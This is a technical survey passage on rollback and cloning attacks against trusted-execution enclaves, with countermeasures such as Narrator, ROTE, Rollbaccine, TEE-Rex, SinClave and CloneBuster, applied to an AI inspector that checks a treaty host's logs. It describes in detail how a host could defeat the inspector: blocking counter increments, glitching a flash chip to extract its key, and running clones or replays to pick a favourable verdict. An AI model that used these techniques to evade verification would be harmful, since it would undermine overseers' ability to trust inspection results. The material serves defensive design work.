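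The researchers defeated the replay-protected counters in two other ways. In the first, they put a small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip of an AMD laptop. When the processor sent a command to raise the counter, the board blocked it and reported success. The firmware accepted this report because the chip signs counter reads but not confirmations of increments, and AMD's firmware never read the counter afterwards to check. The counter kept its old value, so the old file still matched it.

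On an Intel laptop, the processor checked the signatures on responses from a Winbond flash chip. The researchers briefly lowered the chip's voltage, which made it leak its signing key and let them forge any counter value. They had to extract the key only once because Intel's firmware generated it from the same input at every start.

The setup on the AMD laptop tried about four PINs a minute. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 40 hours, compared with 69 days under Microsoft's documented lockout rules. On the Intel laptop, the maximum time to guess a six-digit disk encryption PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days.

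Unlike extracting a key by tampering with the voltage, blocking a message does not break the hardware, so assuming that the hardware is sound does not rule it out. A treaty host could do it in its own building. The researchers did not test servers, but an inspector that raises a counter without reading it back would have the same weakness. AMD could fix this with a firmware update. When the paper appeared in November 2026, neither AMD nor Winbond had committed to a fix, and Microsoft had said it would raise its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits.

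Both kinds of replay-protected storage have had other problems. Werling and colleagues cite earlier attacks on replay-protected memory blocks, some exploiting weaknesses in the protocol and others using electromagnetic pulses. They also found that the counters in all three brands of flash chip returned to zero after passing their maximum, because the standard does not specify what should happen then. Macronix replied that reaching the maximum would take about 680 years at the minimum update interval, but the researchers had done it in six weeks by sending commands directly to the chip.

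### Programs that use a sound counter badly

The misused counter that Jangid and colleagues found in Hyperledger Sawtooth was meant to keep an election fair. This blockchain system chooses who adds the next block by making each participant's enclave wait for a random time. The enclave then issues a certificate that the wait is over. It should issue only one certificate per wait, and the version they studied tried to ensure this in three steps:

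1. Read the counter and check that it still has the value recorded when the wait began.
2. Issue the certificate.
3. Increment the counter.

A participant could start two copies of the enclave that shared one counter. Both copies read the value before either had changed it, so both checks succeeded and the participant got two certificates. The developers fixed this by incrementing the counter at the start. Two copies that increment the same counter receive different numbers, so only one can get the expected value.

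SGXEnabledAccess, which controls access to patients' medical data, had a similar flaw involving a number kept in the enclave's own memory. The patient's device regularly sends a numbered message stating whether access is still allowed, and the enclave should accept each number only once. An attacker could give one old message to two threads and have both compare its number with the last one accepted before either updated the record. The enclave would then accept the message twice. The researchers added a lock so that only one thread at a time could compare and update.

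BI-SGX, a service for analysing private data, had a weakness in how it numbered records. The enclave sealed each record, but the list of record numbers was in an ordinary database outside it. A researcher could ask for record 7 and receive record 3, correctly sealed. If an inspector stored its notes this way, a host could return the harmless February note when asked for March's. The inspector should therefore seal the month and file number inside each note.

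### What the count means to the verifying party

A monotonic counter orders the states of one machine, but it does not necessarily count runs. If an inspector shows its verdict before incrementing the counter, the host can read the verdict and cut the power, and the counter does not record the run. To count every run whose verdict the host could have seen, the inspector has to increment the counter and read it back to confirm the change before showing any result.

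This rule enforces a limit of three attempts on that machine, but a crash can also use up an honest host's attempt. Memoir's method avoids this loss by letting the same job run again, but only if the inspector would give exactly the same verdict.

The verifying party can learn more if the signed report includes the counter's value. If March's report shows 41 and April's shows 44, the host has not accounted for 42 and 43. The inspector may have crashed or returned unwelcome verdicts at those values, and the count would be the same in either case. The report must also identify the counter, because otherwise a host could delete everything, reinstall the inspector and start a new counter at zero.

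A counter also doesn't record runs on other machines. A host with ten servers could install the inspector on each, with a separate counter, and run it three times per server, so no counter would go above three. If a violator has a 5 percent chance of passing each run, those thirty runs would give it a 79 percent chance of passing at least once.

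## Rollback protection kept by other machines

A host that keeps the counter chip in its own building can tamper with it undisturbed. Several research teams therefore store the latest state number, or a hash of the latest state, on machines that the host does not control alone. After a restart, the inspector fetches this value and resumes only if the sealed file matches it. To pass off an old file as current, the host would have to roll back the other machines too.

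### Memory held by the clients

The cheapest place to keep the value is with the clients, meaning whoever sends requests to the enclave. In Lightweight Collective Memory, a 2017 system by Brandenburger and colleagues, each client stores the sequence number t of its last request and a hash h that summarises every request the enclave had handled by then. Client i sends both values with its next request, o. The enclave compares them with its own record of that client and halts if they differ. Otherwise it raises t by one, carries out the request and returns the result with the new t and a new hash:

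h′ = Hash(h ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i)

Suppose two offices of the verifying party send requests to one inspector. If the host restores a file from before the first office's request number 7, that office's next request includes the number 7, which the restored file lacks, and the inspector halts. The host can avoid the halt by running two copies of the inspector and permanently connecting each office to a different one. Lightweight Collective Memory therefore detects forks but does not prevent them. It guarantees that once the host has separated two clients, it cannot bring them back together without one of them noticing, a property called fork-linearizability. The offices can find the fork sooner by comparing their numbers over the telephone. Each reply also gives the number of the latest request that a majority of clients have seen, which stops rising for an office that the host has cut off.

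The clients in Brandenburger and colleagues' system have to trust one another because they all share one encryption key. The system therefore suits a company's staff better than two rival states, since the inspected state could not be a client. The host can also repeat a single request by restoring the inspector's file after each attempt. The numbers match every time, so the client accepts whichever reply arrives. The replies are encrypted, so the host would have to choose among them without being able to read them, but an agreement that shows the host the verdict first would remove that protection.

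### A group of enclaves

In ROTE, by Matetic and colleagues, several machines protect one another against rollback. Each runs a small enclave that stores counters for the whole group. When an inspector updates its state, the enclave on its machine sends the new counter value to the others and waits for enough of them to reply. It then sends the replies back to them for a second confirmation before the inspector continues.

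The number of replies that is enough is called a quorum. Suppose that out of n machines, the host has compromised f and another u may be unreachable. The enclave can wait for only n − u replies, because the rest may never come. After a restart, it again reads the counter from n − u machines, possibly different ones. The two sets share at least

(n − u) + (n − u) − n = n − 2u

machines. At least one of the shared machines must be honest, so n − 2u has to be at least f + 1. This gives ROTE's formula, n = f + 2u + 1. A group that tolerates one compromised machine and one unreachable machine needs four members.

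The distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) points out that a compromised machine can also stop replying. ROTE therefore needs u to be at least f, for a total of at least 3f + 1 machines, to remain both correct and available. This is the classic requirement for groups whose faulty members can behave arbitrarily, so using enclaves does not reduce the number of machines needed.

The blog post uses three machines, A, B and C, to show why. The host controls B and delays all messages between A and C. B agrees on one value with A. The host then rolls B back to its starting state and lets it agree on a different value with C. B ran the correct program both times, but A and C have accepted contradictory results.

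To fix this, each enclave creates a new key whenever it starts. The group then treats a restarted enclave as a new machine, which cannot vote until the others admit it. With this rule, 2f + 1 machines are enough.

### One inspection in Narrator, from write to recovery

*Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses a group of 2f + 1 enclaves, of which at most f may be down or restarting at any time. A quorum is f + 1 members, so with five members, two can be down and the other three still form a quorum. Any two quorums share at least one member. One shared member is enough, because a sound enclave cannot send a false value.

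Applied to the March inspection, a write has five steps:

1. The inspector seals its current state, the March logs and its random seed in a file on the host's disk. It computes a digest, D = Hash(state ‖ logs ‖ seed), and sends it to the Narrator enclave on the same machine.
2. That enclave, the local member, saves its own state and sends D to the whole group with a sequence number.
3. Each member stores D in memory and echoes it.
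4. After three echoes, including its own, the local member sends a second message. Every member that echoed D confirms it.
5. After three confirmations, the local member notifies the inspector, which only now judges the logs and releases the verdict.

If the host then cuts the power, recovery goes as follows:

1. The local member has lost the keys for talking to the group and has to agree on new ones. Before accepting it, each of the other members checks that it is still in contact with the group itself. Any older copy of the local member is left with outdated keys and can no longer take part.
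2. The local member fetches the latest digests from three members and takes the highest-numbered ones. It writes its own digest back to the group under a higher number, in two rounds as before.
3. The host supplies the local member's sealed file, and the local member resumes only if the file matches the digest.
4. The inspector fetches D and checks its own file in the same way. A file from February fails the check. The March file passes, and the inspector repeats the March job.

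Like Memoir, Narrator relies on the program being deterministic, so that a repeated run gives the same result. An AI inspector would have to write to the group a second time to record its verdict before releasing it.

Niu and colleagues tested Narrator on four desktop computers with simulated network delays. A write took 3.9 milliseconds with three members and 5.9 with eleven. It took between 44 and 51 milliseconds when network round trips took 20 milliseconds, as they might between distant data centres. Five members handled 5,880 updates per second in batches of 60, compared with 231 for ROTE and 81 for a TPM counter. Without batching and overlapping rounds, Narrator was no faster than ROTE, and batching would speed up ROTE as well. These differences don't matter for an inspection that needs two writes a month.

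### A cloud service and a ledger

Nimble offers rollback protection as a cloud service. According to *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), a program sends each state update to a coordinator, which appends it to a log in ordinary cloud storage, copies it to three enclaves called endorsers and then replies. Anyone can check the signatures on the log, which would suit a verifying party.

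The drawback is that programmers have to decide which updates need protection and rewrite the program to send them. This took three person-months for HDFS, a file system for very large data sets. That version also sends updates in groups of 100 to save time, so a host can undo the most recent ones before Nimble protects them. When Chu and colleagues turned the grouping off, they measured fewer than 100 writes per second. They were testing a competitor to their own system, but one of Nimble's designers reviewed the experiments.

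The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a ledger that Microsoft's Azure cloud runs inside enclaves. It links its entries through a tree of hashes to prevent rollback. An inspector could store its latest digest in this ledger, which could also list every run. Chu and colleagues use CCF only to record which machines currently belong to a group. Their system contacts the ledger only after a crash, so CCF does not slow normal operation. They do not measure CCF's speed separately.

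### Protection underneath an unmodified program

Rollbaccine, the system by Chu and colleagues, works between the file system and the disk, so the program above it needs no changes. It copies every disk write to at least one backup machine. Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, and Rollbaccine waits for the backup only for those writes and sends the rest in the background.

After a crash, the restarted machine gets a new identity, and CCF records a new membership list that omits the old identity. The machine fetches the hashes of all disk blocks from the most up-to-date backup, scans its own disk and replaces any block that is out of date. In a test with a 600-gigabyte disk, fetching the hashes took 11 seconds and the scan took about six and a half minutes.

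By default, Rollbaccine uses one main machine and one backup, which is enough to recover if either fails. If the host attacks both, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but cannot recover the data. It runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, so an AI inspector could use it as it is, but the inspector would have to mark its attempt count as a write that must survive a crash. Otherwise the host could cut the power before the count reached the disk, and Rollbaccine would treat this as an ordinary crash.

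*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) protects unmodified programs in SGX enclaves by attaching a counter value to their disk writes. The counter can be a local chip or a service such as ROTE. To save time, CRISP reports a write as complete before the counter has advanced. With a simulated local counter, this left the host up to 40 milliseconds to undo the write. A program can call a function that waits for the counter to catch up, and an inspector should call it before releasing a verdict. A crash between saving the file and raising the counter can still lock the program out.

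The published measurements have different baselines, so they do not rank the systems.

| System | Measured result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Collective Memory | 72–98% of the throughput | The same enclave database without rollback detection |
| ROTE | 1–2 ms extra per update on a local network | No rollback protection |
| Narrator, five members | 5,880 updates per second | 231 for ROTE and 81 for a TPM counter |
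| Nimble, without grouping | 1/208 of the throughput on write-heavy tests | Rollbaccine |
| Rollbaccine, PostgreSQL database | 15% less throughput, 19% more delay | A local disk without backups |
| Rollbaccine, mail-server test | 71% less throughput | A local disk without backups |
| CRISP, MariaDB database | 83% of the throughput | The same database outside an enclave |

The mail-server test is Rollbaccine's worst case because it forces a write to disk every four operations. An inspector that reads logs for hours and saves a few numbers would be much closer to the best case.

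### How many replicas may roll back

Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, worked out how many machines, or replicas, a group needs when a host can roll back their disks. Their replicas always run the correct program while they are on, but they can fail between runs. The model has four classes:

- A perfect replica never crashes.
- A benign replica crashes at least once but eventually stays up, and never loses its latest file.
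- A crash-faulty replica stays down or keeps crashing, also without a rollback.
- A rollback-faulty replica restarts at least once from an older file.

The group's task is to store one value that clients can read and replace, such as an inspector's latest digest. Let k be the largest number of replicas in the two faulty classes together, r the number that may roll back and b the number of benign ones. A group that always gives correct answers and keeps working needs

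n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

If k is 2 and nobody can roll back a disk, five replicas are enough. If both faulty replicas may roll back, the group needs seven when at least two honest replicas may restart, but only five when the honest replicas never restart.

The minimum appears in the formula because there are two ways to deal with rollback. The group can let restarted replicas use their disks and rely on the others to outvote them. Each read or write then uses n − k replicas, and any two such sets share at least n − 2k. This overlap must be at least r + 1 so that at least one replica in it has not rolled back. Alternatively, the group can stop reading from any replica that has ever restarted. It then needs k + 1 replicas that have never crashed, so n − k − b must be at least k + 1. The formula uses whichever method needs fewer replicas.

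Ignoring restarted replicas cannot work for long, because every server eventually needs a restart. A replica has to be able to rebuild its memory and rejoin, and Keshavarzi and colleagues show that the obvious way of doing this is unsafe. In their example, a client is writing a new value to three replicas and needs two confirmations:

1. The third replica stores the value, confirms it and crashes.
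2. It restarts and copies the state of the other two, which have not yet received the new value.
3. The second replica then receives the value and confirms it.
4. The client has two confirmations and treats the write as complete, but only the second replica has the value.
5. A later reader contacts the first and third replicas and gets the old value.

If the value were the inspector's attempt count, the host would have regained an attempt without supplying an old file. Keshavarzi and colleagues found similar errors in two published designs. They also found that ROTE, though safe, can get stuck because it needs the same quorum to reply twice in a row.

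Their own algorithm, TEE-Rex, gives each replica a number that goes up at every restart. When the third replica asks the second for its state, it includes its new number, which the second replica passes on with its confirmation to the client. The client can then tell that the third replica's confirmation dates from before the restart, so it discards that confirmation and tries again. A crash would also erase the restart numbers, so each replica stores its next number with the group before using it.

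TEE-Rex needs neither durable storage nor hardware counters, and it never returns an outdated value, even if every replica rolls back. Staying available requires n ≥ d + c + 1 replicas, where d is the number that never stay up and c ≥ d is the number that crash at least once. Five replicas can therefore cope with one permanent loss and two others that restart. Every replica may restart at some point if crashes are separated by at least twelve times the longest message delay, which is a short gap for servers that restart every few weeks. The paper proves these results but does not measure TEE-Rex's speed.

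### Founding, restarting and copying the group

All of these systems need someone to decide which machines belong to the group. In Lightweight Collective Memory, an administrator creates the keys, and ROTE also relies on a trusted administrator. A dishonest administrator could set up a second group with every counter at zero and connect the inspector to whichever group suited the administrator.

Narrator replaces the administrator with a public blockchain. Each new member posts a hash of the membership list and an identifier derived from its program and machine. If a second copy starts on the same machine, it finds the existing entry and stops. Niu and colleagues did not build this part. Because the identifier covers only one machine, a host with five more machines could apparently start another group on them. The verifying party could prevent this by accepting only reports that include the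 hash of the agreed membership list.

Members hold the latest values in running memory, so if most of them restart at once, the survivors can no longer form a quorum. Narrator halts when more than f members are down, and Decentralized Thoughts explains that a group with new keys at each start does the same. Matetic and colleagues state that an attacker can violate ROTE's integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

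Halting protects the count, but someone then has to set up the group again. If the new group starts from zero, the host has succeeded in rolling back the count. Two states could avoid this by restarting the count from the last value they both have on record, such as the one in the latest signed report.

The members of the group are enclaves too, so a host can try to clone them. Niu and colleagues found that an attacker could use ROTE's restart procedure to create two parallel groups, each with its own counters. As part of the repair, Narrator checks that existing members are still in contact with the group. Chu and colleagues describe a simpler attack, in which the host pretends that a machine has crashed, waits for its owner to start a replacement and then divides the traffic between the two. Rollbaccine prevents this by excluding the old machine's identity before the new machine joins.

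Attackers can also target the service that starts enclaves and gives them their secrets. NEC Laboratories Europe warns that a host can run any number of copies of a program by forking this service. The lab's system, ReplicaTEE, records every start and stop in distributed storage that tolerates a limited number of compromised machines.

### Who would own the replicas

Anyone who can switch off enough machines in a quorum system can stop it. Chu and colleagues accept this because customers can take action against a cloud provider that does so, which deters the provider. Nothing similar deters a state that expects a bad verdict. But the inspected state already owns the machine the inspector runs on and can stop an inspection by unplugging it, so being able to stop the replicas as well gives it little extra power. It is harder to decide whether the verifying party should be able to stop them.

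A side with complete control over the records can also block inspections. If every quorum has to include at least one of a state's machines, that state can halt inspections by withdrawing all its machines. If a quorum can form without them, the state has to rely on enclaves in other people's buildings. The table shows the result for five machines with a quorum of three.

| Host's machines | Verifying party's machines | Neutral machines | Who can stop the group alone |
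|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | The host |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The host |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | The verifying party |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | The verifying party |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | The neutral party |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Nobody |

With two owners and an odd number of machines, one owner always has a majority. With an even split of three machines each, a majority is four, so either owner can stop the group.

Two machines for each state and one in a neutral country is the only division in the table that prevents any single party from stopping the group. But if one state withdraws its two machines, the next crash halts the group. The host's two machines and the neutral one can also form a quorum without the verifying party, which is safe as long as the enclaves are sound. If the verifying party fears that the host could break into its own two machines, the group needs seven machines and a quorum of five under ROTE's formula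 (f = 2, u = 2). Three of the seven would be neutral, preferably with different owners so that no single owner could stop the group.

A simpler choice is for the verifying party to own all the replicas, since it is the one that needs protection from rollback. However, it could then halt an inspection and accuse the host of missing it. The host would have trouble disproving this, because a missing reply looks the same whether the verifying party switched off its machines, the host blocked the connection or a cable broke. The agreement could remove much of the incentive for false accusations by requiring a visit from human inspectors whenever the group of replicas is unavailable for more than, say, two days, whoever is to blame.

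The host may also object to encrypted messages going from a machine that holds its secret logs to machines in a rival's territory. Narrator encrypts everything its members send, so the host could not check that only a digest was leaving. A treaty version could send the digest signed but unencrypted, in a message of fixed length. The random seed in the digest would stop the rival from testing guesses about the logs, as long as the seed was long enough and stayed secret.

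## Clones: telling one running copy from another

Even if a group of replicas stops the host from rewinding the inspector, the host can still start a clone, a second running copy of the same program.

Suppose the inspector's counter and its latest file both have the number 7. The host starts two copies of the inspector and gives file 7 to each. Both copies decrypt the file, read the counter, find that the numbers match and resume. The check is correct in both cases because file 7 is the latest. The host then gives the March logs (i₁) to one copy and edited logs (i₂) to the other. The first moves to state f(s₇, i₁) and the second to f(s₇, i₂), and neither has any trace of the other's job.

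Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, point out that this attack on saved state works only if both copies are running between two updates. Once the first copy has saved file 8, any copy that starts later must load that file, which records the March job. An inspector that keeps no state has no such file, so the host can run its copies side by side or one after another.

### Why the copies look identical

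Every copy has the same measurement, because the chip loads the same program each time. On Intel's SGX, the host can launch as many copies as its hardware will hold, and Intel acknowledges that it has no way to tell them apart. Briongos and colleagues explain that copies on one machine also share their sealing keys. If the verifying party checks one copy and gives it a password, and that copy seals the password to disk, every other copy on that machine can open the file.

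SGX stops the host from duplicating an enclave together with its running memory, because the chip does not assign one enclave's encrypted memory to another. It also stops the host from opening a sealed file on a different machine, where the sealing key is different. But the host can still start another copy on the same machine from the sealed file, or a blank copy on another machine. A blank copy is enough for the host if the inspector works only from its code and the logs.

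Wilde and colleagues expect other enclave platforms to have similar limitations, though their study covered only systems based on SGX.

### Two copies that share a counter

BI-SGX, the data-analysis service whose host could return the wrong sealed record, shows how a clone can defeat a counter. As a repair, Jangid and colleagues proposed taking each record's number from a monotonic counter and sealing it inside the record. Briongos and Soriente built this repaired version and attacked it as follows:

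1. The counter is at 7. The host starts two copies of the enclave and gives each a different piece of data.
2. Both copies increment the counter, which rises to 9. The host pauses whichever copy goes first until the other has caught up.
3. Both copies read the counter and get 9.
4. Each copy seals its data as record 9.

The host now has two valid versions of record 9 and can supply either when a researcher requests it. BI-SGX's developers agreed to account for cloning in later releases.

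An inspector could avoid this problem by checking that the counter has risen by exactly one since it loaded its file. Both copies in the example would then read 9 instead of the required 8 and stop. If one copy incremented and read the counter before the other touched it, only that copy could continue. This check works only for copies that use the same counter, so it doesn't cover a copy on another machine.

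### How many enclave applications are open to cloning

Briongos and colleagues published a short version of their survey of 72 SGX applications in 2023 and the full results in a January 2026 paper. They took the applications from two public lists, leaving out software libraries, frameworks and projects without documentation. They studied each application's published design and checked whether the program saved its state. They counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit its state in a meaningful way, beyond stopping it from working.

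Fourteen of the 72 were open to cloning. Three of these had monotonic counters that protected them from rollback, and seven saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back. The remaining four were open to both attacks.

A host could use clones in three ways across the fourteen applications. Five were in-memory databases, where a host could split users between two copies so that some users would not see others' updates. Seven saved their state to disk, and a host could use clones to produce several valid files and choose among them at the next restart. The other two hid people's identities by mixing their requests together, so splitting users between copies would leave each person hidden among fewer others.

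None of the seven machine learning systems in the survey was vulnerable, but this is weak evidence that an AI inspector would be safe. The survey looked for ways to exploit an enclave's state, whereas a host can exploit a stateless inspector by choosing among its random verdicts. The survey may also undercount vulnerable systems. It lists the blockchain Phala as safe because Phala relies on a shared ledger, but Wilde and colleagues cloned it on a local test network.

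Each Phala contract normally runs in one enclave, which receives new transactions through software that its operator controls. Wilde and colleagues started a second enclave from the first one's sealed data and then cut it off from new transactions. When a user sent an encrypted request for the contract's current value, the researchers routed it to the isolated copy. That copy could decrypt the request because both enclaves had the key, and it returned an outdated value.

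### Four families of countermeasure

Phala is one of the 29 enclave-based blockchain platforms that Wilde and colleagues studied. Five were vulnerable, four to cloning only and one to both cloning and rollback. The platforms used four kinds of defence, often in combination.

| Defence | Platforms | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no changing state | 16 | Rules out programs that need a memory; the host can still choose among random results |
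| Create a new key pair at each launch | 7 | Somebody may have to register the keys and replace them after a crash; saved state still needs rollback protection |
| Have a fixed set of clients compare what they see | 2 | Clients must stay online and trust one another; adding or removing one is costly; the host can still choose among random results |
| Tie the enclave's state to a ledger | 21 | The ledger may be slow or split in two; the enclave needs an honest connection to it; the host can still choose among random results |

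An enclave can use a ledger by rebuilding its state from all past transactions, stamping its answers with the latest block number, or publishing a hash of each new state. If it publishes hashes, the ledger can accept a new state only if it follows from the latest one. If two copies start from s₇ and reach different states, the ledger accepts the first hash to arrive and rejects the other.

A blockchain would be fast enough for a monthly inspection, since Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes. The connection is a bigger problem, because the host controls it and could hide recent entries from the inspector. A public blockchain can also split temporarily into two branches, and the host could show a different branch to each copy. Narrator, the replicated counter system, relies on a blockchain to keep a second member from starting on the same machine,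 so a split could defeat that check too.

Fifteen of the 29 platforms prevent the host from choosing among random results. Eight run only deterministic programs, and seven encrypt the result for the client so that the host cannot read it. An inspector could encrypt its verdict for the verifying party in the same way, if the host agreed to let encrypted messages leave its machine.

### A new key for every launch

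The most direct way to tell copies apart is for each one to create its own key pair when it starts. The private key stays in the enclave's memory and disappears when the enclave stops. Two copies of the same program will almost certainly have different keys, even on the same machine.

Twilight, a payment network in Wilde and colleagues' study, uses such keys to stop an operator from claiming a payment twice. The sender encrypts each payment to one enclave's key, so if the operator also passes the message to a clone, the clone cannot decrypt it. A contract on the blockchain records which two keys belong to each payment channel.

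For the April inspection, the method could work like this:

1. The inspector starts, creates a key pair and obtains a hardware report that covers the public key.
2. The verifying party checks the report and registers that key as the only one entitled to judge the April logs.
3. It encrypts a nonce to the registered key. The agreed code will not open the logs without a nonce.
4. The inspector decrypts the nonce, notes in running memory that it has started the job, and judges the logs.
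5. It signs the verdict and the nonce together with its private key, and the verifying party accepts no other signature.

With an ordinary nonce, the host could give the same challenge to a hundred inspectors, but here only one of them can read it. The host can't make that inspector judge the logs twice, because the note in its running memory prevents this, and a restart would erase both the note and the private key.

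The verifying party has to register the inspector's key before the run. Otherwise, the host could launch a hundred inspectors, read all their verdicts and register the key of one that cleared it.

Messages also have to be tied to the right copy. On the Secret Network, each contract instance has its own address, but users' queries included that address unencrypted. Wilde and colleagues changed the address in transit, and a different instance running the same code answered. They recommend moving the address into the encrypted part of the message.

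Instance keys do not prevent private rehearsals. The host has the logs and knows the inspector's code, so it can remove the rule about the nonce and run the altered program as often as it likes. The verifying party would reject these verdicts because the altered program's measurement would be wrong, but the host could still use them to edit its logs until the logs were likely to pass.

### Why someone has to keep the register

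Suppose two copies have keys A and B, and nobody has registered either key. Copy A returns "not compliant" and copy B returns "compliant", but the host forwards only B's report. The verifying party can see that B's key is genuine, but this doesn't reveal that A ever existed. If the verifying party had registered key A beforehand, it would reject B's verdict and ask what had happened to A's verdict.

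Wilde and colleagues attach the same condition to their proposed repairs. New keys would protect Proof of Useful Work only if the network kept track of every registered key, and the users of a lottery contract would have to agree which enclave may draw the winner. Of the seven platforms that use such keys, only three need this kind of record, because the other four are designed so that an operator gains nothing from clones.

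A register that accepts any number of keys would let the host enter all its clones. For an inspection, the register should allow one key per job and keep a record of every key it replaces. The host must not maintain the register, because it could delete clone A's key and enter clone B's after reading the verdicts. If two offices of the verifying party can register keys, they need a shared list. Otherwise, the host could register a different copy with each office.

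### SinClave

In *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023), the verifier makes each enclave recognisable from its measurement. The system addresses a weakness in programs that load much of their code or configuration after the chip has measured them. An AI inspector could easily have this weakness if its measurement covered only the Python interpreter and not the scripts, model and prompt.

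The researchers call their attack on such programs a reuse attack. Suppose a customer wants to send a password to a Python program in an enclave:

1. The attacker starts the genuine Python interpreter in an enclave but has it load a malicious script. The measurement is correct because it covers only the interpreter.
2. The attacker runs a second program outside any enclave, which pretends to be the customer's program.
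3. When the customer asks for proof, the second program sends its own public key to the malicious script, which obtains a genuine hardware report covering that key.
4. The customer checks the report, finds the expected measurement and sends the password, encrypted to the attacker's key.

Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this on two systems for running ordinary software in SGX enclaves, SCONE and SGX-LKL. On SCONE, the malicious script was only 33 lines of Python and 76 lines of C.

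To prevent the attack, SinClave adds one page of memory to the enclave before it starts. The page contains a random token from the verifier and the verifier's identity, so each token produces a different measurement. The verifier saves the state of the hash calculation just before the end, so it can add the new page and get the expected measurement in 32 microseconds without hashing the whole program again. The enclave accepts its configuration and secrets only from the verifier named on the page, and the verifier supplies them only once per token.

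A host could still build two enclaves with the same token, and they would have the same measurement. But the second would be useless because the verifier would not configure it. SinClave therefore also depends on a register, which lists used tokens instead of public keys.

Compared with SCONE alone, SinClave slowed a simple Python program by 1.03%, image classification by 2.49% and the training of a small image model by 13.2%. Fetching the extra page added about 26 milliseconds to each start. Gregor and colleagues expect the method to extend to confidential virtual machines, but they tested it only on SGX.

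If the inspector seals its notes under its exact measurement, a later copy with a new token can't open them, because the new token changes the measurement. To keep the notes readable after a restart, the inspector would have to use SGX's other option, which bases the sealing key on whoever signed the program.

### Time-limited permission to run

When an inspector stops responding, a register has to decide whether to let a replacement start. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes the risk of each choice. If the register lets a replacement start when the host has only paused the old copy, both will run. If it waits for the old copy to respond and that copy has crashed, no replacement can ever start.

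Their solution is a lease, which gives one copy permission to run for a few seconds at a time. The copy must keep renewing it with a central service. Software inside the enclave checks the lease at least once a second and before the program sends or saves anything. A copy that has lost its lease shuts down before it can release a result. The service gives a replacement copy the lease only after the old lease has expired, with a margin for differences between clocks.

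This lets an honest program recover from a crash without human approval. In a test with the MariaDB database, the full system added less than 12% overhead. The system needs a clock that the host cannot alter, and Fernandez and colleagues leave the design of that clock to later work. They also assume that an attacker will not keep the system offline for long, because customers would notice.

Leases stop copies from running at the same time, but not one after another. A 15-hour inspection could run 48 times in a 30-day month without overlap. To prevent this, the lease service would need to record which job each copy was doing and refuse to approve the same job twice.

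### Detecting a clone through the processor's cache

CloneBuster, the system in Briongos and Soriente's paper, lets enclaves detect their own clones without an outside register. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the processor share.

The cache is divided into sets, and each set on the test processor had 16 places for data. Every copy of a protected program fills 12 places in certain sets and repeatedly times how long its data takes to read back. One copy fits, but two need 24 places, so they push out each other's data, and the slower reads reveal the clone. The operating system partly controls which sets a program uses, so each copy monitors all 16 sets it could be assigned.

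Briongos and Soriente tested CloneBuster on BI-SGX while other software was using the processor heavily. It missed 0.04% of clones and gave a false alarm 0.15% of the time. It slowed the programs they tested by about 4 to 5%.

These error rates may still be too high for an AI inspector that runs for hours. In one configuration on an otherwise idle machine, CloneBuster made a decision about every 31 microseconds, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. An inspector that ran CloneBuster continuously and stopped at the first alarm would stop on a false alarm within a second. CloneBuster is better suited to brief, critical steps, such as the moment between incrementing a counter and sealing a file.

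CloneBuster also needs accurate information about the processor, which the machine's operator supplies. Its designers assume that attackers control the operating system but that the cloud provider is honest about its hardware, whereas a treaty host is both attacker and provider. The current version has no defence against an operating system that slows down the program's timer to make slow reads look fast, though the researchers believe they could add one.

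### Claiming every counter on the machine

Proof of Luck, a scheme for choosing who adds the next block to a blockchain, uses hardware counters to guard against clones. According to Briongos and colleagues, when its enclave starts, it reserves every monotonic counter on the machine, which leaves none for a clone. This also prevents other programs on the machine from using the counters.

Wilde and colleagues instead describe each enclave as incrementing the counters before drawing a random number and checking them again at the end. If several copies are running, all but one read an unexpected value and fail.

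The two papers also disagree about whether the scheme is safe. Briongos and colleagues list it as protected from cloning, while Wilde and colleagues include it among the programs that an operator can run repeatedly to choose a result. Both could be right, because the counters may stop simultaneous copies but not consecutive runs. Intel has discontinued the counter service for SGX, so an inspector could not use the scheme in its original form.

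### Programs that run only once

A one-time program cannot run again on a new input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008, using a theoretical memory device that destroys part of its contents when read. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version built from ordinary computer parts costing less than $500.

The main example is a company that sells a genetic test in a box. The customer's genome never leaves the box, and the customer cannot discover how the test works by trying many genomes. The box uses an Intel technology that gives one protected program control of the whole machine, so no clone can run beside it. A flag in the box's security chip records whether the program has already run, and only the correct program can read or change it. The program checks the flag and changes it before doing anything else. The test took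 about 33 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues also built a version based on garbled circuits, which turn a program into an encrypted circuit of simple logical steps. The box holds two keys for each bit of the customer's input and releases only the one that matches. Rerunning the circuit on the same input gives the same result, so repetition is harmless. This would be ideal for an inspector, but even the simple genetic test took 52 minutes, so the method is far too slow for a large language model.

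A treaty version could reverse the usual ownership, with the verifying party supplying a sealed box each month and the host loading its logs into it. The box would need its own signing key so that the host could not substitute a verdict from another machine. The host would want to inspect the box for hidden transmitters. Zhao and colleagues assume that the customer cannot easily interfere with the connection to the security chip, which is risky to assume when the host is a state with its own laboratory.

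### Three hard cases

A defence against clones has to deal with copies on one machine, copies on several machines and an honest inspector that crashes.

| Defence | Copies on one machine | Copies on different machines | Honest restart after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter that must rise by exactly one | At most one continues | No protection | Works if the latest file matches the counter |
| New key at each launch, with a register | Only the registered copy can judge | Only the registered copy can judge | Needs a new registration |
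| SinClave | Only one copy per token gets its configuration | Only one copy per token gets its configuration | Needs a new token |
| Leases | One copy at a time | One copy at a time | Automatic once the old lease expires |
| CloneBuster | Detects simultaneous copies | No protection | Automatic |
| Claiming every counter | Blocks simultaneous copies | No protection | Needs a way to release the old claim |
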